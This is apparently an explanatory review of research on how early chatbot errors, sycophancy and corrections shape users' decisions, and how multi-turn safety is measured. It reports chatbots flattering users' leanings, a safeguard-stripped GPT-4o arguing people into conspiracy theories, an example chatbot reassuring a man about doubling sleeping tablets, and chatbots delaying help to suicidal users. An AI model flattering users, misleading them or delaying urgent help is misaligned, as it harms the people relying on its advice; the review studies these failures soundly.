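The experts gave the suggestion an average weight of 0.51, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. Moving halfway is sensible if the two estimates are equally good, because averaging cancels some of the error. But the experts moved toward the suggestion whether it improved their estimate or made it worse, and the effect seemed stronger under time pressure.

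The influence of an early answer also depends on what the user has already read. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews swayed people most when they came before the reviews. People who had read the reviews first often didn't revise their opinion at all. So the first answer probably has the most influence on a user who has nothing to compare it with.

### Answering instead of holding back

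People who realise that they don't know something can wait or ask somebody else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so that relying on it would not be a sensible shortcut.

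The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer. In the versions with money at stake, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing.

| Experiment | AI advice | Without AI | With AI | Without AI, money at stake | With AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | On request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310 people) | On request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
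| 2 (812 people) | On request | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 (843 people) | On request | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (853 people) | Automatic | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. The AI group answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct. Confidence, measured only in the second experiment, averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

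Under these payment rules, answering pays only if you are more than 50% sure. In the last experiment, people without AI lost an average of just under 1 cent per question, while people with AI lost about 6.5 cents. The payments still made AI users somewhat more careful. They asked for advice less often when it was optional, and in the last experiment their share of correct answers rose from 7% to 14%.

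Nobody knows whether people would say "I don't know" as rarely if the AI were usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues also did not record whether participants looked for answers elsewhere, so those who stopped saying "I don't know" may still have been searching. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) gives more direct evidence about searching, because its participants could check a chatbot's answers on the web. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to end up with the right answer when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, but more likely to when it was right.

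### Confidence in what the user already thought

In the film experiments, people became confident in an answer the AI had supplied. A chatbot can also make users more confident by agreeing with them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 US adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to split money between savings and shares or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided at once or chatted with one of two chatbots for two and a half to four minutes. One chatbot had ordinary instructions, and the other had the same instructions plus one sentence telling it to help the person feel confident in their leaning.

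Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Of the points it raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the other version. The researchers then compared people who had leaned in opposite directions to see whether a chat drove their decisions further apart.

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in choices by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap among people who had no chat. This is strong evidence against the common fear that a flattering chatbot always pushes people further in the direction they already leaned. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82% had predicted the opposite. The more sycophantic chatbot had no measurable effect on choices in either direction.

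Confidence in the initial leaning, measured separately as the gap between the two sides, fell by 0.07 standard deviations with the ordinary chatbot and rose by 0.12 with the more sycophantic one. The fall is doubtful because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between people and tasks. The rise remained significant, as did the difference between the chatbots. A chat of a few minutes can therefore strengthen an early commitment without changing the later decision.

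After the ordinary chat, people also became more confident that their final choice was the best one for them. Some of that confidence was justified, because they became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

Conlon and Schwardmann checked 102 other models and found all of them sycophantic, but none as sycophantic as their exaggerated version. The check used only first replies to standard opening messages, so it didn't measure how flattering the same models become after hundreds of turns. Infrequent AI users moved away from their initial leaning less than regular users did. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users expect flattery and discount it, which would leave newcomers more exposed.

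### What the user asks next

A wrong answer does less damage if the user questions it, but users often take their questions back to the same chatbot. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in the replies of a GPT-4 chatbot. They logged the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who ranked survival items, summarised an article and planned a trip, with a search engine available next to the chatbot. Some of those who relied most on the errors had hesitated over them, asked the chatbot follow-up questions and then accepted them, much as Allan Brooks did when he took his doubts to ChatGPT.

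The logs show that asking again is weak protection against errors. But everyone in the study received planted errors, so there was no comparison group whose follow-up questions started from a correct answer, and the study can't measure how far the first answer shaped what people asked.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) studied how errors pass in the other direction, from the user to the assistant. Participants ranked survival items on their own before getting an assistant's advice. The advice tended to repeat mistakes from their rankings, and the more mistakes it repeated, the worse the participants' final rankings were.

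Users made those mistakes themselves, but a chatbot's error could probably carry through a conversation in the same way. Once the man with the tablets believes that two are fine, he may write "since two is OK, should I take them together?" Models already tend to build on their own early answers, and now the user appears to agree with the wrong one. The result is a loop like those Weilnhammer's team tested with simulated patients. Nobody seems to have traced a chatbot's factual error through the whole loop with real people.

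### From advice to action

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those in the advice groups said they had followed its advice.

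That figure overstates the effect of the advice conversations, because 59.5% of the hobby group also reported following advice, only 16 percentage points fewer. The reports were also unverified, and someone who already meant to see a doctor could truthfully report following advice to see one. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%.

People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, which is the more worrying result. The researchers did not vary the stakes, so this is only a correlation. Nearly all of the advice was also sound. A filter caught potentially harmful replies, 0.09% of the total, before participants saw them. Without the filter, 0.96% of participants would have received at least one, a higher rate because each participant was exposed to multiple replies. The trial is therefore good evidence that people act on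 ordinary advice, but it provides little evidence about whether they would act on dangerous advice.

A November 2026 experiment with real money found no such influence. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 572 people. Those making decisions chose how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, either after discussing it with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or on their own. People found the chatbot much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

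The experiment can't exclude a moderate effect. A calculation from the reported test puts the effect of AI advice, compared with no advice, anywhere between a fall of about £10 and a rise of £1. The chatbot also gave people little reason to change their minds. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, its suggestions averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think it was accommodating the user's view.

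In another experiment, 266 people either discussed controversial topics with a chatbot or read fixed statements. Their opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's stance shifted more and ended up closer to theirs. Personalising the chatbot increased both shifts. Evidently, a chatbot's early answer does little to change an opinion someone already holds.

These results are compatible with the film experiments if the effect depends on how firm the user's view is before the conversation. Few people have a firm view on the colour of a cartoon turtle, but most have some idea of how generous they want to be. Maier's team also asked people in the advice groups for a preference before the chat, a step that seemed to protect the trainee teachers. A first question about an unfamiliar medicine is more like the film questions. This explanation rests on a comparison of very different studies, and no single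 experiment has tested it.

### Early errors and late errors

Most of this research varies whether advice appears, how flattering it is, or whether it comes before the user's own judgment. It doesn't compare the same error placed early in one conversation and late in another. There is good evidence that an answer can influence a user's later decision, but it is therefore unclear whether an early answer has more influence than a late one.

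Some experiments have varied when errors occur, but they mostly used image classifiers (programs that label pictures) and measured trust instead of decisions. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) recruited 116 people to review 40 images of insects and similar animals. The classifier labeled 19 images correctly and 21 incorrectly. All the correct labels came first in half the conditions, and all the wrong ones came first in the other half.

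Seeing errors early made people who had studied entomology trust the classifier less throughout the session. Those who saw correct labels first trusted it initially, then trusted it less when the errors appeared. Novices trusted it in either order because they could not spot its mistakes.

Average trust over a session is a poor measure of a lasting effect. If a person's trust followed the classifier's running accuracy, their average would be lower when the errors came first, even if they ended the session equally trusting in either order. The change in trust during the session is more useful, because experts who saw errors first adjusted their trust less than those who saw correct labels first.

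In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted an AI image classifier less when it made a mistake late. They showed 364 people 14 images each, with either no mistakes or a single one at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 for a mild mistake in the same position. Trust dropped significantly in a military scenario but not in one about moderating social media. Participants often forgave an early mistake once the classifier started labeling images correctly.

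Two differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. Nourani's participants saw 21 errors in a row, while Freel's saw one at most. Freel's participants also rated their trust only at the end, so if the mistake came on the last image, no correct answers followed that could restore trust. Freel and colleagues report that experiments with robots also conflict. Some found that late failures reduce trust more, and another found the same for severe early failures. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), which studied a deliberately bad cybersecurity chatbot, found no apparent link between trust and task order.

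A clear answer about trust would still not settle the question about decisions, because a person usually has to notice an error to lose trust over it. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), trust fell among people who spotted a flaw in a model's reasoning and stayed near its normal level among those who missed it. The man with the tablets has no reason to trust the chatbot less after turn 1, because the reassurance looked fine to him. A late error that he notices might protect him by making him doubt the earlier advice. Early errors could therefore do more harm than late ones while reducing trust less.

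*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found limited evidence that users' trust in a chatbot grows over time. In one experiment, reliance was already at 83% on the first trial, leaving little room for it to rise. If that holds in ordinary chats, users are about as ready to accept an error at turn 1 as at turn 20, and the early error has more turns in which to influence them. That would weaken the argument that late errors are more dangerous because users slowly come to trust the chatbot.

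### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would randomly assign people to conversations that differ only in where one piece of wrong advice appears. To avoid putting anyone at risk, the question could be whether a fictional patient can safely combine two medicines. The neutral replies would be as long as the wrong one but give no view on the question.

| Group | Reply at turn 2 | Reply at turn 9 | Participant decides after |
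|---|---|---|---|
| No error | Neutral | Neutral | Turn 10 |
| Early error | Wrong advice | Neutral | Turn 10 |
| Late error | Neutral | Wrong advice | Turn 10 |
| Early error, early decision | Wrong advice | – | Turn 3 |

Comparing the early-error and late-error groups measures the effect of timing. But in the early-error group, eight turns pass between the advice and the decision, so people may forget the advice. The last group helps check this because its participants decide one turn after the error, as in the late-error group. None of the conversations should contain a correction, because retracted information often keeps affecting people's reasoning (the continued influence effect), and testing that would need separate groups.

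In one version of the experiment, all the chatbot's other replies would follow a script, which would isolate anchoring and confidence. In a second version, participants would ask their own questions and the chatbot would answer live. The researchers could leave the wrong advice on the participant's screen but remove it from the model's input. If the chatbot then repeated the error more often than it did in the no-error group, the error must have reached it through the participant's messages.

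Researchers should record participants' final decisions, their confidence, the wording of their later questions and whether they open an on-screen medicine leaflet. Some participants should also be free to decide at any time. An early error may do more damage simply because people have longer to act on it, and a fixed decision point would hide this.

A study would need nearly 400 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 40% of people making the unsafe choice. Four groups would require about 1,550 people, roughly as many as Conlon and Schwardmann recruited.

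## Whether a later correction undoes an earlier error

At turn 5, the chatbot properly warned the man with the sleeping tablets. Whether the warning made up for the chatbot's reassurance at turn 1 depends on what that reassurance had already changed.

A correction can give the user accurate advice, change what he believes, and lead him to drop conclusions and plans based on the error, such as taking a second tablet whenever he sleeps badly. If he has already acted on the error, the correction can at most limit the damage, for example by getting him to call a pharmacist. The error also remains in the conversation history, so the correction has to stop it from influencing the chatbot's later replies.

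### The argument for relying on a correction

Suppose a chatbot makes an error and later corrects it. The argument that this makes the conversation safe has five premises:

1. The user is still there to read the correction.
2. The user believes it.
3. The user revises whatever they inferred from the error.
4. The user has not yet done anything irreversible.
5. The chatbot does not withdraw the correction when the user pushes back.

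Suppose the chances are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9 (these numbers are invented). Each is conditional on the premises before it being true, so 0.7 is the chance that someone who has read and believed the correction also revises their inferences. The chance that all five hold is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.41

The correction would therefore fully repair the error only about 41% of the time, although no single step fails more than 30% of the time. Raising the 0.7 to 0.9 would increase the total to 52%, while never withdrawing a correction would increase it only to 45%. These figures apply only when the chatbot notices its error. If it notices half of its errors, the 41% falls to about 20%.

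A correction can still be useful when a premise fails. Someone who has already taken two tablets can still get help, for instance.

Most research examines whether people believe a correction and revise what they inferred. There is less evidence about the other premises. In the UK trial of personal advice, most people reported following a chatbot's advice within two to three weeks, but the trial did not measure how soon they acted. Some models keep correct answers under pressure much better than others. It seems to be unknown how often people leave a conversation before the correction arrives.

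### Why retracted information keeps its influence

People can continue to rely on retracted information even when they remember the retraction, which is known as the continued influence effect. In the standard experiment, participants read a news report that gives a cause for an event and later withdraws it. They then answer questions that do not mention the retraction, and many of their answers still depend on the withdrawn cause.

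One main explanation, the retrieval-failure account, is that the claim and its retraction are both in memory, but the claim comes to mind automatically while recalling the retraction takes effort. The other, the model-updating account, is that the problem starts earlier, when readers revise their mental picture of the event, called a situation model. The retracted claim often connects the other details in that picture, and removing it would leave a gap, so readers revise the picture only in part.

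If the only problem were retrieving the correction, a chatbot might just need to remind the user of it right before they decide. If people don't fully update their situation model, the correction also needs to replace the information it retracts.

*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested the two accounts with 435 people. The participants read a report about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in the river. The third paragraph blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste, and the sixth stated that there was no evidence against the company. Each statement came from a named reporter, whom the researchers described either as a journalist with a good record or as a blogger with a bad one.

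Half the participants read these descriptions just before the statements. The other half read each description only after answering nine questions about how they understood the event. After 45 minutes of other tasks, everyone rated six statements, including one about whether the company should take responsibility.

When the descriptions came early, a credible accuser strengthened the continued influence effect and a credible retractor weakened it by about as much (standardised effects of 0.35 and −0.32). When the descriptions came late, the effects were 0.03 and −0.05, neither distinguishable from zero. This is hard to explain by retrieval alone, because the late group also had the descriptions long before the final test. In both groups, the understanding participants showed right after the retraction predicted their final judgments.

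This is good but not conclusive evidence for the model-updating account. The late group may have forgotten the descriptions. The researchers also measured the situation models rather than assigning them at random, so the link between those models and the final judgments is a correlation. In the early group, participants' original understanding still predicted their judgments after accounting for their updated understanding, as if the retraction had added a new version without deleting the old one. Because everyone read both the accusation and the retraction, the experiment can't show how much the accusation still influenced judgments.

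Participants who had not yet learned the accuser's reliability believed him about as much as those who had read that he was credible. A chatbot user may be in a similar position if they build a plan on an answer and only then learn that the answer was unreliable.

### Correcting misinformation written by AI

Chatbots often display a general warning that they can make mistakes. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such warnings help. In two experiments with 1,223 US adults in total, participants read a misleading ChatGPT-written article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone, and then rated their agreement with related statements.

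In the first experiment, ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article did not reduce people's reliance on the article's claims. A passage before the article explaining why AI output can be biased or made up lowered people's trust in AI generally, but they still accepted the article's arguments about as much as people who had not read the passage.

The second experiment used a longer warning and added a debunking message after the article. The message summarised the main criticisms of the theory and said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. The reported test statistics allow a rough estimate of how much of the article's influence each measure removed.

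| Measure | Share of the article's influence removed | Significant reduction? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about AI, before the article | about 30% | No |
| Debunking, after the article | about 43% | Yes |
| Both | about 76% | Yes |

The effects of debunking and warnings did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not establish that debunking works and warnings do not. The warning may have had a smaller effect that the experiment could not confirm. With both measures, reliance was no longer significantly higher than among people who had not read the misleading arguments, but this isn't strong evidence that the influence had gone, since an estimated quarter of it remained.

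The debunking message was only 77 words and did not answer every argument. A more thorough correction worked much better in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026). In the first of four experiments, 1,092 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. When it argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told these participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level.

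The pattern was the same with the standard GPT-4o, which raised belief by about 12 points before the correction lowered it by 15. People can evidently abandon a belief that a chatbot has just given them. However, Costello and colleagues measured belief immediately after the correction, and participants who had just learned of the deception may have been keen to say they no longer believed the theory. The first conversation had also increased belief in other conspiracy theories. The results reported after the correction cover only the theory discussed, so they don't show whether the correction also reversed that increase.

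Another error may also enter the conversation after a correction. In *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation* (Tang, Burston and colleagues, 2025), 1,576 US parents viewed invented Reddit discussions about the HPV vaccine, which protects against a virus that can cause cancer. Parents who saw a bot correct the myth that the vaccine causes autoimmune disease scored 3.53 out of 5 for accuracy on that question, compared with 3.26 for parents who saw no discussion. When another user then raised a second myth, further correction by a bot or a person did not significantly improve beliefs about either myth.

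Tang and colleagues think that parents' views became fixed once they saw competing claims. The scores also fit a less discouraging explanation. Accuracy on the first myth was still between 3.42 and 3.50 in the groups that saw a second correction, so most of the gain may have survived, though the study was too small to confirm it. On the second myth, parents who saw it uncorrected scored 3.60, and parents who saw nothing scored 3.58. The myth apparently hadn't measurably lowered accuracy, so there was no loss for a correction to reverse.

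### Correction by the chatbot itself

Unlike these studies, *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) tested a chatbot that takes back its own mistake. Each of 120 people recruited online talked for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly social chatbot that made small talk about food and hobbies. During a conversation about health, Drew stated a common myth. The myths were that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron and that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed.

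Participants rated how strongly they believed the statement and then made more small talk. Finally, either Drew, a web page, or an expert chatbot named Dr. Kerry corrected the error. The corrections used a "truth sandwich", which puts the false claim between two statements of the truth. The chatbots also asked people for their reasoning, challenged it with evidence and invited them to reflect.

| Source of the correction | Average fall in belief | Trust in Drew | Drew's perceived expertise |
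|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All the ratings used seven-point scales. The drop in belief did not differ significantly between the groups, but people trusted Drew significantly more when it had corrected itself. Sen and Lee conclude that social chatbots should correct their own mistakes instead of leaving this to others.

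The belief results are encouraging, but the study had no group in which the error went uncorrected, so some of the fall might have happened without a correction, for example because people reconsidered when asked a second time. The groups were also small, so differences of around one point between the sources remain possible. The reported statistics imply that the analysis included about 102 people, not 120.

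The trust result has a similar gap. Trust was higher after Drew corrected itself than after a correction from outside, but nobody measured trust before the error or in people who never saw one. Drew may have kept its credibility by correcting itself, as Sen and Lee believe, or it may have gained some.

The setting also made correction easier. Few people care much about the iron content of spinach, and participants had no time to act on the advice. The correction was far more elaborate than a typical chatbot apology, and participants rated their belief immediately after it. The results might be quite different a week later, or for someone who had already changed their medication.

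Sen and Lee also found that people who had disclosed more about themselves changed their belief more when Drew made the correction (a correlation of 0.38), but not when Dr. Kerry or the web page did. They suggest that designers should build rapport partly to prepare for later corrections. That seems premature, because the difference between the Drew and Dr. Kerry groups was barely significant and participants decided for themselves how much to disclose. Rapport may also have made people believe the myth more strongly to begin with, leaving more room for their belief to fall.

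### When keeping trust is a good thing

Whether a user should keep trusting a chatbot after an error depends on how reliable it is. A user who stops trusting a chatbot that makes few mistakes and catches most of them will ignore a lot of good advice. But if the chatbot catches only one mistake in ten, a user who takes each correction as a sign of honesty will be too ready to believe the nine it misses.

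Drew's error and its correction were both planned, so the experiment provides no evidence that people's trust matched Drew's reliability. Some participants drew the wrong lesson, including one who wrote that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". A chatbot's parameters stay fixed during a conversation, so it may repeat the same error to the next person who asks.

People's trust can also rise after a chatbot misleads them. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, trust in generative AI increased by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people whom the chatbot had argued into a conspiracy theory, compared with 0.37 among people it had argued out of one. (The researchers measured this before the correction.)

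Self-correction seems better for trivial errors, since it changed beliefs about as much as an outside correction and kept the conversation friendly. When the advice is serious, an outside correction may help the user by lowering their trust in the chatbot. Allan Brooks recovered from his delusion only after a different chatbot contradicted ChatGPT. If he had trusted ChatGPT less from the start, he might have looked elsewhere sooner.

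### Correcting the history or erasing the error

Even after a correction, the original error can affect the chatbot's later replies. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) calls this problem context pollution and expresses it as an inequality that holds on average:

P(correct reply | user's messages and chatbot's earlier replies) < P(correct reply | user's messages alone)

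In other words, the model would do better if it could not see its own earlier replies.

Huang and colleagues looked for context pollution in 729 replies that GPT-5.2 generated for real conversations. They found at least one case in 59 of 150 conversations. When they replaced the chatbot's earlier replies with neutral filler of the same length, every case disappeared. The content of the earlier replies mattered rather than their length, as in the padding experiment by Li and colleagues. But with those replies removed, the model could hardly copy their mistakes, so the result doesn't show that the new replies were better overall.

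*Mutable Transcripts* (2026) proposes letting users correct, remove or reframe earlier turns instead of adding a correction at the end. The SIM-VAIL experiment that replaced a bad reply with a safer one tested this kind of edit, and the chatbots' later replies improved.

However, erasing an error from the history does not erase its effects elsewhere. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using AI agents that had to fill a grid, such as a weekly plan, with the right values. They stopped the agents at 319 points where an agent had entered a wrong value. They then edited the history in different ways, left the wrong value in the grid, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over.

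| What the history contained | Share of the next values the new model got right |
|---|---|
| The original error | 50% |
| The error and a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The error and a truthful note giving the right value | 66% |
| A false record that the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

The false record made the history look clean and even contained the right answer, yet the new model did worse than with no edit. Most of the loss came from other parts of the grid, and the researchers have no explanation for it. The rest may have occurred because the model didn't revisit a value that the record marked as done.

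The truthful note also came as a message from the user, made clear that work remained, and left the mistake visible, so the experiment does not show how much of its advantage over the false record came from being truthful. In a further test, a note that identified the error without giving the right value had no clear effect, while one that gave only the right value raised the score by about 12 points. About three quarters of the full note's benefit was in the one value it named, so even a good correction did little to improve the rest of the grid.

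In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues kept the same record but varied whether the change it described was actually there. Agents had tried to change a database, and the record showed either that the change had succeeded or that it had failed. When the change was missing, a false report of success reduced the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When the change was present, the same report was true and raised the share from 38% to 49%.

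A human user's past actions correspond to the wrong value left in the grid. Suppose an app deletes the reassurance from turn 1 after the man has taken a second tablet. The deletion keeps the model from repeating the bad advice, but it also removes the best clue that he may have taken too much. This is an analogy, since the experiments involved agents and not conversations with patients, but it suggests that erasure is safest when the app catches an error before the user reads it. Once the user has seen the error, the history should keep a record of it and a clear correction.

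Starting a new conversation also removes the chatbot's error from the history. But it removes what the user said about their prescription and the wine at dinner too, unless the user mentions them again. The user may even carry the error into the new conversation by asking how to take two tablets instead of whether to take them.

### What a good correction contains

Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, found that repeating a false claim in order to correct it made the claim less believable. Some people worry that repetition has the opposite effect because it makes the claim more familiar. In the study, 74 students read 12 pairs of news articles. The first article in each pair gave a cause for an event, such as arson for a fire. The second left that cause unchanged, gave a different one, or reminded readers of the original cause before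 ruling it out and giving the new one.

On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance on the original cause was 0.70 without a correction, 0.55 with a new cause alone and 0.49 with the reminder as well. Readers who got the reminder were more likely to recall the false cause (65% compared with 53%), but also more likely to recall that it had changed (53% compared with 32%). Every group in Wong and colleagues' study read the original cause, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 0.49 was due to the error. People may want more money spent on preventing arson even if they haven't read about any. Corrections also helped skilled readers more than less skilled ones, which is a reason to keep corrections simple.

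A correction should also address why the person believed the error. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories by answering each person's own reasons with facts and alternative explanations. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without presenting counterevidence, the effect disappeared.

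The warning at turn 5 of the sleeping-tablet example is accurate, but it never mentions the reassurance at turn 1. Since the warning comes right after he mentions wine, he could easily conclude that wine was the only problem and still believe, because of the earlier error, that two tablets are fine on other nights.

A better correction would say that the earlier reassurance was wrong whether or not the user had drunk wine. It would explain why the prescribed dose is a limit and what he can safely do about a bad night. It would also ask how many tablets he has taken, because the right advice for the next hour depends on the answer. If he says he has taken two before and was fine, the chatbot should acknowledge this without changing its advice.

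## Measuring safety over a whole conversation

The chatbot in the sleeping-tablet example would pass a test that scored only its last reply, because its warning at turn 5 was sound, but it would fail one that scored its worst reply, because of the reassurance at turn 1. So even if a judge scores every reply accurately, the overall result depends on how researchers combine the scores.

### Seven measures, three conversations

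Suppose a judge rates the harm in each reply from 0 to 10, and a reply that scores 5 or above counts as a failure. Here are three invented conversations of five turns each.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, turns 1 to 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 8 | 8, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 |
| Average turn | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Worst turn | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Last turn | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Turn of first failure | 5 | 1 | None |
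| Recovery | Unknown | From turn 2 | Nothing to recover from |

A and C have the same average turn score, although A contains a very harmful reply and C contains only slightly careless ones. Harmless turns also lower the average. If A's user had chatted about the weather for ten more turns, A's average would have dropped to about 0.5, even though the harmful reply would have been just as harmful.

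The worst-turn score catches that reply, but it can't distinguish A from B. The score can't fall as a conversation gets longer, so comparisons are fair only between conversations of the same length.

B has the best last-turn score of the three, which makes it look safe, but its user may have acted on the advice at turn 1, four turns earlier.

The turn of first failure distinguishes A from B, but it depends on where researchers set the cutoff between safe and unsafe. If a score of 2 counted as a failure, C would fail at turn 1 and have three failures in total, more than A or B.

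Survival, a term from medical statistics, is the share of conversations that are still free of failures after n turns. For these three it is two thirds after turns 1 to 4 and one third after turn 5. Researchers can also calculate it from the hazard at each turn (h), the chance of a first failure among conversations that have not yet had one:

survival after n turns = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)

The hazard is 1/3 at turn 1, zero at the next three turns and 1/2 at turn 5, where only A and C are still free of failures and A fails. That gives 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as before. This version has the advantage that it can include conversations of different lengths, because each one counts toward the hazard only while it is running. It assumes that users who leave early would have had failures as often as those who stay, which does not hold when users leave because the chatbot upset them.

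Recovery is a return to safe replies after an unsafe one. B recovers at turn 2, though its score doesn't reach zero until turn 3. A failed on the last turn, so there is no way to tell whether it would have recovered. A test of recovery therefore has to continue for several turns after a failure. A recovery rate covers only conversations that went wrong, so a chatbot that recovers nine times out of ten could still be worse than one that seldom fails.

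The last measure is the time to a needed intervention, which is the number of turns between when the chatbot should step in and when it does. Suppose C's user hints at suicide at turn 2 and the chatbot first suggests getting help at turn 4. The delay is two turns, but C's low harm scores don't reflect it. To measure the delay, experts have to decide when the chatbot should have stepped in.

Which measure to use depends on the kind of harm. When a reply gives a dose of medicine that someone may take immediately, the worst turn and the first failure matter most. When the woman with OCD keeps asking for reassurance, every reply might score 2, so measuring by the worst turn would make a damaging conversation look like the safest one.

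### When help came in a suicide-risk study

*Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the suicide-risk study that presented the same user messages in three ways, shows how much timing can matter. It uses 12 scripts of five user messages each. In eight, the user moves from general distress at turn 1 to a first real warning sign at turn 3, clear risk at turn 4 and acute danger at turn 5. Four of these users are open about their risk, while the other four reveal it through hints, farewells or denials that don't fit the rest of what they write. The remaining four scripts are controls, in which the user is severely distressed but not suicidal.

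For each risk script, three experts in psychiatry, suicide prevention and digital mental health decided before the test by which turn the chatbot should have directed the user to real-world help and how urgent that advice had to be.

In July and August 2026, the researchers put the scripts through the consumer versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-5.6 Sol), Google's Gemini (3.5 Flash) and Doubao (Seed2.1), a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. They used three formats:

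- **Isolated messages:** each message went into a new conversation by itself.
- **Collected history:** each message went into a new conversation together with all the user's earlier ones, but none of the chatbot's replies. An instruction told the chatbot to consider all the information.
- **Live conversation:** the five messages went into one conversation, with the chatbot replying to each.

This produced 540 replies. Two trained raters scored them without knowing which chatbot had written each one, and a third settled disagreements. An intervention counted as timely if it met the experts' deadline, was urgent enough, gave the user a clear step to take and contained no major safety error. Running eight risk scripts on three chatbots gave 24 cases per format.

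| Outcome | Isolated messages | Collected history | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely intervention | 10 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Appropriate help by turn 3 | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Appropriate help by turn 4 | 9 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Appropriate help by turn 5 | 15 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Replies that recognised suicide risk (turns 3 to 5) | 65% | 85% | 71% |
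| Control replies that wrongly saw suicide risk | 12% | 22% | 18% |

The chatbots did barely better in the live conversations, where they had everything the user had written, than when they saw one message at a time. The difference was two cases, which could easily be chance. Live replies also became less urgent in 12.5% of the steps from one turn to the next, even though the user's risk never fell. With the collected history, this happened in 5.2% of steps.

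Liu and colleagues argue that scoring only the last reply overestimates safety, because a chatbot may recommend help only once the danger is unmistakable. Their results support this mostly for isolated messages, where five of the 15 successes at turn 5 came too late. In the live conversations, only one of 13 successes came too late, and most of the other live conversations failed under both measures.

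### Why the gap doesn't show what caused it

Timely intervention was 37.5 percentage points less common in live conversations than with the collected history (95% confidence interval 25 to 50). The difference was in the same direction in seven of the eight risk scripts and was zero in the eighth. Both formats contain the same user messages, but only the live one contains the chatbot's earlier replies, which may explain the difference.

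But the collected version also differs in that it puts all the user's statements next to each other, starts a fresh conversation every time and explicitly tells the chatbot to take everything into account. That instruction might explain the whole gap, since a model told to consider five worrying statements together is more likely to respond to their combined meaning. Comparing a single prompt with a live exchange is a clean test for drift only if nothing else changes, and Liu and colleagues state that their design can't isolate the effect of the earlier replies.

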